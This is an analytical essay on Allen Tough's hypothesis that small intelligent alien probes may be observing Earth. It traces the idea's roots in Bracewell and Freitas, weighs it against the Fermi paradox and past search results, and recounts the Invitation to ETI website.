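# Allen Tough's hypothesis that small intelligent alien probes may be observing Earth

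## What did Allen Tough propose, and on what grounds?

Allen Tough's hypothesis is that a small alien spacecraft, run by a very intelligent computer, may already be observing Earth. Tough, a Canadian professor of education and futurist, published the idea in May 1998 in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, under the title *Small Smart Interstellar Probes*. He argued that if people will soon be able to send tiny robot explorers to other stars, civilizations thousands of years older than ours could have done so long ago, and would have had reasons to. He concluded that anyone looking for extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI, whether biological or machine) should look nearby as well as far away.

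Tough (1936–2012) spent 33 years on the faculty of the University of Toronto and became known for studying how adults teach themselves, mostly without schools or professionals. According to *Founder Allen Tough*, a biography on his website Invitation to ETI, a book and a lecture by the astronomer Harlow Shapley got him interested in aliens in 1963. He began working half-time in 1981 to make time for the subject, published his first major paper on it in 1986, and from November 1994 concentrated on the possibility that ETI had already reached the solar system. In 1997 he retired early to do research full time. Shuch writes in *Remembering*, his SETI League obituary of Tough, that Tough was still helping to analyse a possible detection in his last days, after he had lost the ability to speak.

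### Bracewell's messenger

The scientific search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mostly uses radio and optical telescopes to look for signals from distant stars. The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed searching by radio in 1959, and the astronomer Frank Drake began listening to two nearby stars in 1960. That same year Ronald Bracewell, a radio scientist at Stanford, argued that they were using the wrong approach.

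Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, supposed that the nearest advanced society lies 100 light-years away. About a thousand plausible stars lie within that distance, and neither society would know which one the other was orbiting. To signal them all, the other society would have to run a thousand transmitters, each well above a megawatt, for many years, and Earth has had nobody to answer for nearly all of its history. Bracewell thought it made more sense to send a thousand modest probes, one to orbit each star at a comfortable temperature. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a small transmitter inside our solar system can easily produce a stronger signal at Earth than a huge one 100 light-years away.

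Bracewell also described how the conversation would start. The probe listens for local radio and repeats what it hears, so that the people on the planet notice an echo arriving seconds or minutes late. They repeat it back to show that they have noticed. Bracewell gave the probe "a complex computer" so that it could converse, and wrote that such a probe "may be here now, in our solar system". He pointed to some odd radio echoes from the 1920s as the kind of thing to watch for. According to Centauri Dreams' *Thinking about Bracewell Probes* (2026), critics have refuted the best-known attempt to attribute them to a probe, though the echoes remain puzzling. A craft sent to find a civilization and talk with it is now called a Bracewell probe.

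Bracewell argued that probes are worthwhile only if civilizations are neither too common nor too rare, a condition Tough later left out. As Freitas (1980) summarised in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, radio is the better choice when neighbours are about 10 light-years apart, probes are better at about 100 light-years, and contact by any means is virtually impossible at about 1,000. The reason is that greater rarity implies shorter lifespans. Bracewell assumed that a suitable star takes five billion years to produce an advanced society. If one suitable star in a thousand has such a society now, societies must last about five million years on average, which leaves plenty of time for slow travel. If only one in ten million has one, the average lifespan is 500 years and the nearest neighbour is 2,000 light-years away. He also accepted that a few years of careful watching without result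 would suggest that nobody is within range.

Robert Freitas, later a nanotechnology researcher, did the most to keep the idea going before Tough. His *Interstellar Probes* (1980) compared the theoretical energy needed to send a bit of information by photon and by spacecraft. Photons needed less, but at reasonable probe speeds the difference was only a factor of ten or a hundred, which he thought a very powerful civilization would ignore. It would choose on other grounds, and on those he preferred probes. A probe can hold a real conversation and keep exploring without using more of its makers' resources. It need not reveal where they live, and if they die out it still holds their history.

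Three years later Freitas (1983), in *Debunking the Myths of Interstellar Probes*, answered a dozen objections in a combative two pages. (Tough cites another Freitas paper from that year, which answers fourteen.) Freitas disputed the complaint that probes cost more than radio. He argued that running a one-gigawatt beacon for a million years uses "exactly" as much energy as sending a 100-kilogram probe at a tenth of light speed to each of a million stars, one a year. This is roughly right, since the beacon uses 3.2 × 10^16 joules a year and each probe carries 4.5 × 10^16 joules of kinetic energy. But the comparison ignores launch losses and braking, and the beacon signals its targets continuously while each star gets only one visit. His answer on reliability is weaker, because it extrapolates from the 99.99 per cent reliability assumed in Project Daedalus, a paper study of a starship nobody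 has built, to an 82 per cent chance of surviving 100,000 years.

### The argument, step by step

Tough adopted most of this and added that the probe could be tiny and that its computer could be smarter than anyone on Earth.

1. Humans will very probably be able to launch small, smart, cheap probes to nearby stars within 200 years, perhaps within 40.
2. The Sun is a relatively young star, so most civilizations in the galaxy are probably much older than ours and reached this ability long ago.
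3. Some of them have a motive for sending probes: scientific research, security, dialogue with other civilizations, or preserving a record of their own culture.
4. For these purposes a probe works better than a radio broadcast.
5. So some civilizations have probably sent probes to many stars, and one may well be here.

The claim about age has wide support among people who think there are civilizations to find. Tough's 2000 essay *How to Achieve Contact* collected estimates of how far ahead of us a detected civilization would be, which ranged from thousands of years to several billion. The astronomer Ray Norris put the chance of a lead under a million years at less than one in a thousand. Tough usually assumed a lead of 100,000 years. All these figures depend on the assumption that other civilizations exist, so they are not evidence for it.

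The argument requires only one sender with one motive. Research is the motive that best explains why a sender would pick Earth. Tough imagined a civilization choosing stars whose planets have oxygen, ozone or methane in their air, then leaving a probe to wait thousands of years for something interesting to evolve, or millions if it could repair itself. Earth's air has contained oxygen for about two billion years, so a sender choosing targets this way would not have needed to detect human broadcasts.

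Probes have the clearest advantage over radio in research and surveillance, because a broadcast gathers no information. For dialogue, their advantage is smaller than Tough suggested. A probe can learn the local languages, tailor its message to its audience, reach people who never thought of listening for radio, and keep quiet if the news would do harm. But at a tenth of light speed it takes 1,000 years to travel 100 light-years, in which time two civilizations could have completed five exchanges by radio. Tough proposed using both, starting with radio and switching to the probe when it arrives. He gave no separate argument for the motive of preserving a culture. Unlike a beacon, which needs someone to keep it running, a stored record can outlast the people who made it, as Freitas had already argued.

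Tough also suspected that civilizations use radio only for a short time, and that one 5,000 years ahead of us might have stopped using it 4,500 years ago. That is a guess, but some researchers still doubt beacons. In *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes*, Gertz and Marcy (2022) proposed replacing them with a chain of relay stations that pass narrow beams of light from one to the next.

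### Possible, reasonable, hard to imagine otherwise

Tough states his conclusion inconsistently. Within a few sentences, he writes that it "seems reasonable" that at least one civilization has sent a probe to monitor us, then that it is "hard to imagine" that none has, and then, summing up, that a probe's arrival is "quite possible". These are three different claims, and they need different amounts of support.

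The five steps are enough to show that such a probe is possible. It would not violate known physics, and there has been enough time for one to reach Earth.

Whether Tough's hypothesis is "reasonable" depends on how many civilizations send probes and how far the probes go. Tough conditions it on there being "several" advanced civilizations in the galaxy, and in his example, one civilization's probes cover every relevant star within 300 light-years. Bracewell roughly estimated that there are a thousand suitable stars within 100 light-years and ten billion in the galaxy. At that density, about 27,000 suitable stars lie within 300 light-years, or one in 370,000 of the galaxy's total. So about 370,000 civilizations, far more than several, would have to send out probes before we should expect one of them to have us in range. That number can include extinct civilizations whose probes still work.

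Self-replicating probes would change the calculation, because each could build copies of itself from asteroids or other local material and send them to more stars. A single sender could eventually reach the whole galaxy. Tough mentions this as one option and quotes an estimate that it would cost about $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. The physicist Frank Tipler, who made the estimate, used the idea of such probes to argue that intelligent aliens do not exist.

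When Tough wrote "hard to imagine", he was describing what he could imagine, and his premises don't support a claim that strong. By 2000 he had settled on "a reasonably good chance" that a probe has reached Earth, if ETI exists in the galaxy. This is a fairer statement of his view, but it is still generous unless the probes replicate or the senders are very numerous.

### The probe and its antenna

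Tough compared his probe's size, weight and price to those of a magnum of champagne, and thought they might be even lower than a hockey puck's. Bracewell had suggested a probe about the size of a human head, with a virus as the conceivable lower limit. The computer in Tough's probe would steer it to a promising planet, study whatever it found there and decide what to do next. The probe would also diagnose and repair its own damage. He pointed to braking methods that the physicist Robert Forward and others had discussed.

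People who heard this tended to ask what kind of antenna would let a probe the size of a hockey puck communicate across light-years. Tough first replied that it might not have to. A probe that needs no instructions needs no antenna to receive them, and it might explore and act as a diplomat on its own, reporting only when its mission ends, if ever. He saw four ways it could report. The probe could unfold a very thin antenna it had brought along, build one from an asteroid using molecular machinery, borrow equipment from a friendly local civilization, or use some means of communication its makers had found that needs no antenna.

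The last of these could cover almost anything, and borrowing works only if there is someone to borrow from. The other two resemble more recent proposals. Centauri Dreams' *A Deeper Dive into the Proxima Centauri Swarm* describes a fleet bound for the nearest star, in which each craft has room for 169 small optical apertures that both take pictures and send the data to Earth. Each aperture is 200 millimetres across, so the craft is metres wide, however little it weighs. It seems easier to make a probe light than to make it small. *Nanotech Away Missions* describes a version of building on arrival, proposed by the geneticist George Church, in which probes the size of living cells would multiply at their destination and make a communications device there.

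### How much energy it takes

Tough wanted to show that launching a probe need not take an enormous amount of energy. In a 2000 essay, he cited the engineer Forrest Bishop's point that the energy needed by an interstellar "nanoprobe" can be expressed in terms of a car battery, and contrasted this with critics' claim that star travel would take more than the world's entire energy supply. He also called a tenth of light speed "sufficient" for a machine that can make a long journey.

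Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. A tenth of light speed is 3 × 10^7 metres per second, so one kilogram moving that fast carries about 4.5 × 10^14 joules. An ordinary car battery (12 volts, 60 ampere-hours) stores about 2.6 million joules, enough to accelerate 6 micrograms to that speed if no energy were lost. Bishop probably had probes this small in mind. Fandom's *Starseed launcher*, a fan-written encyclopedia entry, describes his scheme as firing "extremely small" probes at a third of light speed. The same battery could accelerate only half a microgram to that speed.

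A hockey puck weighs about 170 grams, nearly 30 million times the 6 micrograms in the car battery comparison. The car battery and champagne bottle comparisons therefore describe different probes, though Tough let the reader picture them as one. The lighter probe would have to fit its sensors, shielding, brakes and transmitter into a few micrograms, while one as heavy as a puck would need almost 30 million car batteries.

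The larger figure barely weakens Tough's argument. A full kilogram moving at a tenth of light speed has as much kinetic energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in about five days. Losses might multiply the energy needed many times over, and a probe that stops itself also needs fuel for braking. Freitas estimated that a fusion-powered craft that speeds up to a tenth of light speed and then brakes would start with five times its final mass. A civilization far ahead of ours could easily supply this energy. It could also send the probe more slowly. At one hundredth of light speed, the kinetic energy is a hundred times smaller and a trip of 300 light-years takes 30,000 years. That is not a long time for a machine that Tough expected to stay at its destination for thousands of years more.

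### How the forecasts turned out

To support his claim that humans will launch probes within 200 years, Tough relied on progress in computers, robotics, nanotechnology and spaceflight, and he quoted people who were willing to give dates. Several of those dates have now passed. (An astronomical unit, or AU, is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.)

| Forecast | Who made it | Due | December 2026 |
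|---|---|---|---|
| A probe launched to travel 10,000 AU | Daniel Goldin, head of NASA, 1997 | 2007–2017 | No launch |
| A basketball-sized interstellar probe | Goldin and Wesley Huntress of NASA, 1997 | 2022 | No launch |
| A human-equivalent computer for $1 | Freitas, 1996 | 2021 | Missed on price |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Eric Drexler, 1995 | 2015–2025 | Missed |
| Full-scale nanotechnology | Freitas, 1996 | About 2056 | Open |
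| Human probes to nearby stars | Tough, 1997 | 2037–2197 | Open |

The missed dates do not undermine the argument, because a century's delay is small compared with a civilization's lead of 100,000 years. They are more useful for judging which parts of the probe are hard to build.

The probe's computer has proved easier to develop than its other parts, or at least has come sooner. In 1997 Tough allowed up to 200 years for high-level machine thinking, and his best evidence was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had just beaten the world chess champion. By late 2026 AI models hold conversations in most written languages, write software and carry out long tasks without anyone guiding them. A machine that learns a planet's languages from its broadcasts and then talks to the inhabitants no longer sounds far-fetched. But the strongest models are still large and expensive, running on racks of chips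 in data centres, and the ones that fit on a phone are a good deal weaker.

Spaceflight has progressed more slowly than Bracewell expected. In 1960 he wrote that humans would probably send probes to nearby stars in the twentieth century, but Centauri Dreams now mentions the end of the twenty-first. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is only about 170 AU from the Sun. According to *Fermi Explorer*, a Centauri Dreams article on a proposed first, largely symbolic mission to another star, today's technology reaches only Voyager-like speeds.

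Engineers have come to share Tough's view that interstellar probes should be small. Breakthrough Starshot, a $100 million research programme announced in 2016, aims to use ground-based lasers to accelerate craft weighing a few grams to a fifth of the speed of light. At that speed, even one gram has about as much energy as 700,000 car batteries store. The programme has not yet sent anything to the stars, but research on the approach continues. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (Norman, 2026) summarises a new study of laser-driven craft weighing about a gram.

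These would be poorly suited to observing a planet, however. A Starshot craft has no brakes and would pass its target once, at 60,000 kilometres a second. The writer Paul Gilster, quoted in Principium's *Interstellar News* (2026), expects any interstellar mission launched in the next thirty years or so to be "essentially shooting blind", with little idea of what it will find. Tough's probe would have to stop, stay for a very long time and keep itself in working order.

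Tough relied on nanotechnology for this, and his forecasts look weakest there. He expected "universal assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom and copy themselves, to make probes at about a dollar a kilogram, but nobody has built one. There has been some progress on self-repair, and much less on self-copying. Centauri Dreams' *Immortal Interstellar Probes* reports experimental electronics that have healed radiation damage between 1,000 and 10,000 times. *Picogram-scale probes explore nearby stars* (2022) quotes Church's observation that most living cells weigh around a picogram, a trillionth of a gram, and can replicate from simple chemicals, which is "impossible for all current human-made machines". Bacteria support Tough's idea to the extent that they prove physics allows a very small machine to copy itself. But they do so in warm water with food at hand, while Tough's probe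 would have to do it on an asteroid, after a journey of centuries, and produce a working spacecraft.

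## Does the argument survive the Fermi paradox and the searches made so far?

Tough took his low estimate of the cost of exploring the galaxy with probes from Tipler's 1980 paper, "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist". Tipler argued from this low cost that intelligent aliens do not exist, while Tough argued that their probes may be observing Earth.

Tipler built on the work of the astronomer Michael Hart. Their argument is closely related to the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The paradox is that alien civilizations have had plenty of time to spread through the galaxy, yet we see no sign of them. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Hart seems to have been the first to infer in print that they therefore do not exist.

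### Why Hart and Tipler thought we are alone

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called "Fact A", that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He then tried to rule out every explanation except that they do not exist.

Hart argued that the difficulty of star travel doesn't explain why aliens aren't here. He calculated that a fusion-powered ship could reach a tenth of light speed and brake again if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which he considered modest. Lack of time is also an unlikely explanation. Settlers advancing at that speed would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused between trips, and the galaxy is around ten billion years old. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the first travellers had set out only in the last two million years.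 Other proposed explanations are that aliens prefer contemplation, destroy themselves or treat Earth as a nature reserve. Hart replied that any such reason would have to hold for every civilization at every stage of its history. If aliens came long ago and left, we would still need to explain why none came later and stayed.

Tipler replaced the settlers with self-replicating probes. In a 1980 paper quoted in *More Recent Developments*, he explained that he thought they would be so cheap because, once a probe arrives, its makers can use all the resources of that planetary system. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he estimated that probes with present-day rockets would reach every star in the galaxy within 100 million years. At a tenth of light speed, they would need a few million years.

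Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extended the argument beyond our galaxy. In his model, expansions can begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Half the universe is already full if more than about one expansion starts per million galaxies. But Kipping assumed that no new observers arise in the regions an expansion covers. Small, quiet probes would not have prevented us from arising even if they filled the galaxy, so our existence is no evidence against Tough's hypothesis.

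The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone would have noticed a small, silent probe. Tipler wrote that aliens are "not obviously present" on our planet or in our solar system, and Tough could have agreed. Hart's Fact A is a stronger claim, and Tough's probe would make it false if a machine that can hold a conversation counts as an intelligent being. Hart considered the possibility that aliens are still here, which he called "the UFO Hypothesis", but he gave no argument against it beyond remarking that very few astronomers believed it.

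In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* (1983), Freitas denied that anyone had established the absence of alien objects. David Viewing had already published an argument similar to Hart's in 1975, but concluded that people should look for probes as well as signals.

### What 4,500 crossings would mean

In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of the kinds of alien technology people might detect, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) give a simple estimate of how much time a civilization has had to cross the galaxy. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a craft moving at a tenth of light speed would cross it in about a million years. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so one civilization could have crossed the galaxy about 4,500 times since Earth formed.

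This assumes that the civilization lasts for all 4.5 billion years and never stops travelling. Even then, the crossings would be weak evidence that anyone had come here, because a craft can cross the galaxy without visiting most of its stars. A single craft that stopped every five light-years would visit 20,000 stars per crossing, or 90 million in 4,500 crossings. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so the craft would have missed more than 99.9 per cent of them. To visit nearly all of them, a civilization would need a huge fleet or probes that copy themselves.

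Vidal and colleagues call Hart and Tipler's conclusion flawed because people have barely begun to search systematically for probes or traces of past visits. This is a good reason not to treat the absence of alien visitors as a fact, but it does not make a visit any more likely.

### The step to "at least one"

Tough inferred from the existence of "several" civilizations that at least one of them has sent a probe here. Suppose each of N civilizations has an independent chance p of having done so. The chance that none has is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one has is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

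| Civilizations (N) | Chance that each has sent a probe here (p) | Chance of at least one probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 in 370,000 | 0.003% |
| 370,000 | 1 in 370,000 | 63% |
| 0 | any value | 0 |

The chance that Earth lies within 300 light-years of a given civilization is roughly 1 in 370,000. Nobody knows N, the number of civilizations, or p, the chance that a given civilization's probes have reached Earth. For ten civilizations, the chance that at least one has sent a probe here ranges from almost zero to better than even, depending on the guess for p. Self-replicating probes could push p close to 1 for any civilization that launches them, but it would still be uncertain whether any civilization ever did and whether the copying works.

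The formula also fails if civilizations have a shared reason not to send probes. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no machine can keep itself in repair for centuries between the stars. If none can, every civilization fails, so the chance of a probe being here can't exceed 50 per cent even with a million civilizations. An agreement to leave young planets alone would have the same effect. Hart thought it implausible that everyone would behave alike, and Kipping cites later work that calls this assumption the "monocultural fallacy". But that objection doesn't apply to an engineering obstacle, because the laws of physics are the same for everyone.

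Hart used the same arithmetic to argue that if there were many civilizations, at least one would have spread everywhere and settled here. Since none has, he concluded that there must be few or none. If probes travel only 300 light-years, Tough needs hundreds of thousands of civilizations to make a visit likely, and then has to explain why none of them started the kind of expansion Hart and Tipler described. Each civilization's chance of starting one would have to be less than about 1 in 370,000.

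Tough's argument is stronger if it assumes a few civilizations and self-replicating probes. Those probes would have to spread across the galaxy by copying themselves, stop before they used up too much material, and cause no damage here that we have noticed. That is possible, but it is much more specific than the claim that some civilizations send probes.

Some of the usual replies to Hart and Tipler would also weaken Tough's hypothesis. Kipping describes models in which civilizations expand unevenly and leave large regions empty. If we live in one of these regions, other civilizations may exist, but their probes have not reached us. Kipping thinks such gaps are less likely for machines, which do not need habitable planets.

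### What the searches could have found

A bottle-sized object in space is extremely faint. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with higher numbers for fainter objects, and the naked eye can see to about magnitude 6. An object 30 centimetres across and about as dark as the Moon's surface would be around magnitude 23 at the Moon's distance, even when fully lit.

Freitas and the astronomer Francisco Valdes published two searches, in 1980 and 1983, that used optical telescopes to look for objects at the Earth–Moon Lagrange points, where the gravity and motion of the two bodies balance so that a craft can stay in place with little effort. They found nothing. Freitas thought the searches should look for probes 1 to 10 metres in size, and Tough described their target as "a fairly large alien probe". At the Moon's distance, a dark object three metres across would be about magnitude 18,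 a hundred times brighter than the bottle. The wide-field Schmidt camera at Palomar Observatory in California, one of the best survey instruments of the time, could detect nothing fainter than magnitude 21, so these searches could not have ruled out a probe of the size Tough had in mind.

Freitas argued in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) that the surveys of the day could not have spotted even a 1-to-10-metre probe more than 0.01 to 1 AU from Earth, so at least 99.999 per cent of the space within Pluto's orbit was unexplored for objects that size. Telescopes have improved since, but a bottle-sized probe is still very hard to spot. A telescope that can see to magnitude 24 could not see a dark 30-centimetre probe beyond around 700,000 kilometres, less than twice the distance to the Moon. A sphere of that radius contains between one and two trillionths of the space within Pluto's orbit. A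 shinier probe would be visible farther away, but nearly all of that space would still be out of range.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, tried to work out how confident these failed searches should make us that a region contains no probe. They began with even odds that it contains one. If people have searched a fraction f of the region in enough detail and found nothing, the probability that it is empty rises to 1/(2 − f). If the search was too coarse to detect a probe, the probability stays at one half.

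They also assumed probes of 1 to 10 metres. They estimated that people had searched 70 to 100 per cent of Earth well enough to find one, which gives at least a 75 per cent chance that Earth has no probe. They estimated no more than half for the Moon, which gives a chance of about 65 per cent at most. They estimated a tenth or less for Mars and a thousandth or less for the asteroid belt and beyond, so the probability for these regions stays close to one half. Even a good picture from lunar orbit might not distinguish a 10-metre spacecraft from a 10-metre boulder.

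For an object the size of a bottle, the Moon's figure also drops to one half, because the best images they discussed have a resolution of 0.5 metres. Earth is the only place where people might have come across something that small, and they might have mistaken it for litter. The deep ocean and the underground remain largely unexamined. Vidal and colleagues add that between 5 and 300 tonnes of material from space reach Earth every day, and nobody monitors all of it.

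The "one half" in these results comes from the starting assumption, which is very generous. If Earth, the Moon, Mars, the asteroid belt and the Kuiper belt of icy bodies beyond Neptune each had an independent even chance of containing a probe, there would be a 97 per cent chance of at least one before anyone looked. If the Moon instead started with a 1 per cent chance, searching half of it well and finding nothing would lower that to about 0.5 per cent. The calculation is more useful for comparing how well people have searched different places than for estimating how likely it is that a probe exists.

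In 2019, the physicist James Benford proposed a more selective search that would examine Earth's co-orbital objects, small asteroids that take about as long as Earth to orbit the Sun. They would give a lurker, a hidden probe that observes Earth, a nearby base with raw materials. His proposal only suggests where to look, so it doesn't yet limit what might be there. A telescope on Earth might detect an asteroid's odd colour or orbit, but finding a bottle-sized probe on one would probably require sending a spacecraft.

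### Flashes on old photographs and in Earth's shadow

Human-made satellites and debris now make it hard to spot anything unusual in Earth orbit. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, describe two ways around this problem that astronomers have already tried.

One search method uses photographs taken before October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A flat, shiny surface turning in orbit would reflect brief flashes of sunlight, and several flashes in a straight line would suggest a single moving object. In earlier work, Beatriz Villarroel's group found two candidate alignments on plates from the 1950s that it considers statistically significant. The group also points to three bright star-like dots that appeared and vanished within 50 minutes on 19 July 1952. It says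 these flashes are of unknown origin and may not be reflections from orbiting objects.

In 2024, the astronomers Nigel Hambly and Adrian Blair compared the shapes of the supposed flashes with those of other images on scans of the same survey, and concluded that the marks were probably flaws in the photographic emulsion. They suggested that copying the original glass plates might have caused them. The shapes may not be conclusive, since a flash lasting under a second would also look different from a star that the camera recorded for most of an hour. But flaws in plates are common, and a mark that appears once on an old plate can't be observed again, so the flashes are weak evidence for probes.

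This method could in principle detect a probe as small as a bottle. A flat mirror 10 centimetres square in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, could briefly look as bright as a sixth-magnitude star. If the glint lasted half a second during a 50-minute exposure, it would leave a mark like that of a star of about magnitude 15, easily bright enough to show on the Palomar plates. But the probe would need a mirror-like surface, angled to reflect sunlight toward the telescope at some point during the exposure.

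The other method is to look inside Earth's shadow, where satellites have no direct sunlight to reflect. Anything bright there must be producing its own light or lie beyond the shadow. Villarroel and colleagues tried this with images from the Zwicky Transient Facility, an automated sky survey in California. Of 11,029 brief events in one sample, 262 were in the shadow. The researchers found that these were mostly asteroids and image problems. They considered one detection significant, an uncatalogued object or set of objects that may well be an asteroid.

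Villarroel's group also ran a computer search of 224,168 images taken in or near Earth's shadow. The search found none of the dotted trails that spinning satellites leave, though it readily found them in comparison images taken elsewhere, so looking in the shadow seems to filter out satellites. But it also picked up thousands of isolated points and streaks that the researchers have not explained individually. With a single telescope, they can't tell whether a streak is a meteor in the atmosphere or a light far above it. They therefore plan a network called ExoProbe, whose telescopes will watch the same patch of sky together and measure distances.

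A probe's size hardly affects whether the survey could detect it. A half-second flash of roughly 20 watts of red light, sent in all directions from geosynchronous orbit, would be about at the survey's detection limit. A bottle-sized probe could produce that flash, but one trying to stay unnoticed would have no reason to. The survey would also miss a dead probe.

### Can anyone test for a probe that hides?

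Tough supposed that a probe could "remain silent and undetected" if contact might harm us. A critic can object that this makes the hypothesis impossible to refute, because good hiding could explain every failed search. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu accept this objection for advanced aliens who deliberately conceal themselves, and call that idea a distraction from scientific work. They consider it a separate, testable possibility that we have missed probes because space is large. Hart had already complained that nobody had proposed a way to test the idea that aliens keep Earth as a zoo.

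In his 2000 essay, Tough proposed using several strategies at once, since we do not know how a probe would behave. A physical search might still find a probe that will never talk to us. A probe willing to talk might answer an invitation, although the invitation on his website has had no authentic reply. A probe waiting for us to be ready might respond if we prepared for contact. He wanted these efforts to run alongside radio and optical searches and a search for huge engineering projects around other stars.

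This is a sensible way to look for something we know almost nothing about, and any of the strategies could prove Tough right. But the objection remains, because even if they all failed, there could still be a probe that hides well and ignores invitations. People can test narrower claims, such as that there is no shiny object over a metre wide in a particular orbit. Confirming many such claims would make Tough's hypothesis less likely, but only very slowly if the probe is the size of a bottle.

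### UFOs and the reception in SETI

Tough knew that talk of alien craft near Earth would remind people of UFOs. He wrote that SETI researchers should not let the UFO field's reputation frighten them away from a promising strategy. He said SETI differs from that field in its commitment to scepticism and peer review, its safeguards against hoaxes and self-delusion, and its protocols to prevent premature claims.

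These are differences in method. Many UFO believers share the basic claim that something alien may be here now, and Tough did not keep the subjects entirely apart. He suggested laboratory tests of supposed alien "implants" and automatic instruments at promising sites to record any craft. He also wondered whether some schizophrenics who believe they are extraterrestrials might be less deluded than we assume, a more far-fetched idea that did not help his case with sceptics. But the tests he proposed for physical evidence could have produced results against UFO claims as easily as for them.

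Later researchers differ on how far to separate the search for probes from the study of unidentified aerial phenomena. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu use the term "non-terrestrial artifacts" partly to distinguish robot probes from piloted flying saucers. Villarroel and colleagues search only at geosynchronous orbit and beyond, in part to avoid picking up secret military equipment, though they speak approvingly of university projects on unidentified aerial phenomena. Vidal and colleagues include these phenomena in their review and argue that it would be absurd for a probe to travel for millennia to a living planet and then study only the lifeless parts of its system.

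The search for nearby probes is now a small but recognised part of SETI, though Tough's influence on it is less clear. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu trace the question of whether aliens are observing us to Bracewell, and Villarroel and colleagues introduce the subject through Bracewell, Carl Sagan and Freitas. Tough's most distinctive suggestion, a very clever probe no bigger than a bottle, has had little effect on the sizes researchers look for. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu kept to the 1 to 10 metre range that Freitas had used in the 1980s. They did not ask for such searches to take priority over more conventional SETI.

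## What happened when Tough invited a probe to reply on the Web?

Throughout 1995 and early 1996, Tough tried to work out how to detect a very clever probe that might be hiding. In June 1996 he decided it would be easier to ask the probe to get in touch. Tough's *The Internet as a Gateway to ETI* (2002) gives the reasoning in three steps.

1. A small, smart probe has quite likely reached Earth.
2. Such a probe has monitored our telecommunications for years, learned our main languages and discovered the Internet.
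3. It probably searches for terms such as "alien probe" to learn what people think about the subject, so it will find any invitation that the search engines list.

The second step is reasonable if the probe is as capable as Tough supposed. He pointed out that security agencies already intercept email as it passes through satellites and microwave relays. But the third step requires more than listening, because most Internet traffic travels through cables and nobody can use a search engine without sending it a query. The probe would have to go online like any other user, as it would to reply by email.

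In 1999 a sceptic asked whether any scientists really believed that ET monitors the Web, and called the idea "a little bizarre". Tough replied, "Yes, 60 of them", meaning the people who had signed the invitation, as quoted in Owen's *Web-mediated SETI* (1999). But people could sign without being very confident in the idea. The physicist Paul Davies explained why he had agreed to sign in *If You're Out There, ET, Log On* (1998). He called the project a long shot, though no more so than conventional SETI, and liked that a conversation with a nearby probe would have no thousand-year delays.

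### The invitation

Tough uploaded the invitation to his personal AOL pages on 21 November 1996 and submitted it to the major search engines on 9 December. About 20 people advised him informally. On 27 October 1998 a much larger group reissued the invitation in its own name, and the project moved to its own web domain in 2001. The hundredth signatory joined in May 2007, according to Shuch's *Memo to Signatories, June 2007*. Besides Davies, the group included Freitas, Norris and the science fiction writer David Brin. They signed as individuals, but 14 sat on the main international SETI committee, as Invitation to ETI's *Who We Are* notes. Tough also wanted the United Nations, UNESCO and other official bodies to issue invitations, but he wrote in 2000 that none had shown any interest.

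The invitation addresses the probe as "you" and proposes a scientific, educational and philosophical dialogue with people around the world. Tough imagined this lasting several years, mostly on the Web. He listed five benefits, most of them for humans: we would learn about the probe and its makers, get help with problems such as war and bad government, understand the universe better, feel less alone in it, and cooperate with the probe on joint projects, perhaps including a symphony.

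The signatories also posted ten groups of questions, which Tough compiled from more than 1,000 suggestions by 224 people in 12 countries. In Invitation to ETI's *Our Questions for Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, they ask where the probe came from, who else lives in the galaxy, how humans can end war and what still puzzles the probe about the universe. They ask what humans could do for the probe only in the last group. They also ask the probe to withhold knowledge that people would use to build worse weapons or to gain power over others.

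The invitation is mostly a request for help. It might appeal to a probe sent to teach, but one sent to observe can already read nearly everything we publish and would gain little by answering.

Tough stopped running the project day to day in August 2005, and Paul Shuch, head of the SETI League, became its principal investigator. Shuch was less optimistic about finding a probe soon. Centauri Dreams reported in 2008 that Tough had bet the first confirmed ETI would turn up in our solar system, and that Shuch had taken the other side because he thought a probe would be very hard to detect. But Shuch argued in the SETI League's *Isn't the Invitation to ETI Futile?* that the website is useful even if no probes exist, because it makes a statement to the people of Earth and helps them think about contact.

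The site was still online in 2026, but there is little sign that anyone maintains it. The newest dated item on Invitation to ETI's *News Page* is from 2007. The *How To Contact Us* page was last updated in June 2015, three years after Tough's death, but still lists him as the owner. It gives an email address for ETI and includes a promise that at least one team member reads every message. Nothing on the site shows whether anyone still does.

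### Who replied

By 2000 about 30 people had replied, and Tough thought most of them were deluded, juvenile or joking. By 2002 he counted about 65 messages claiming to be from ETI. Scarlett Wang, the project's manager, put the total after nine years at 75 in *Have We Got a Message from ETI?*. Tough's *About the Invitation to ETI*, a project page last updated in 2011, gives "approximately 60", which is probably an old figure that nobody corrected.

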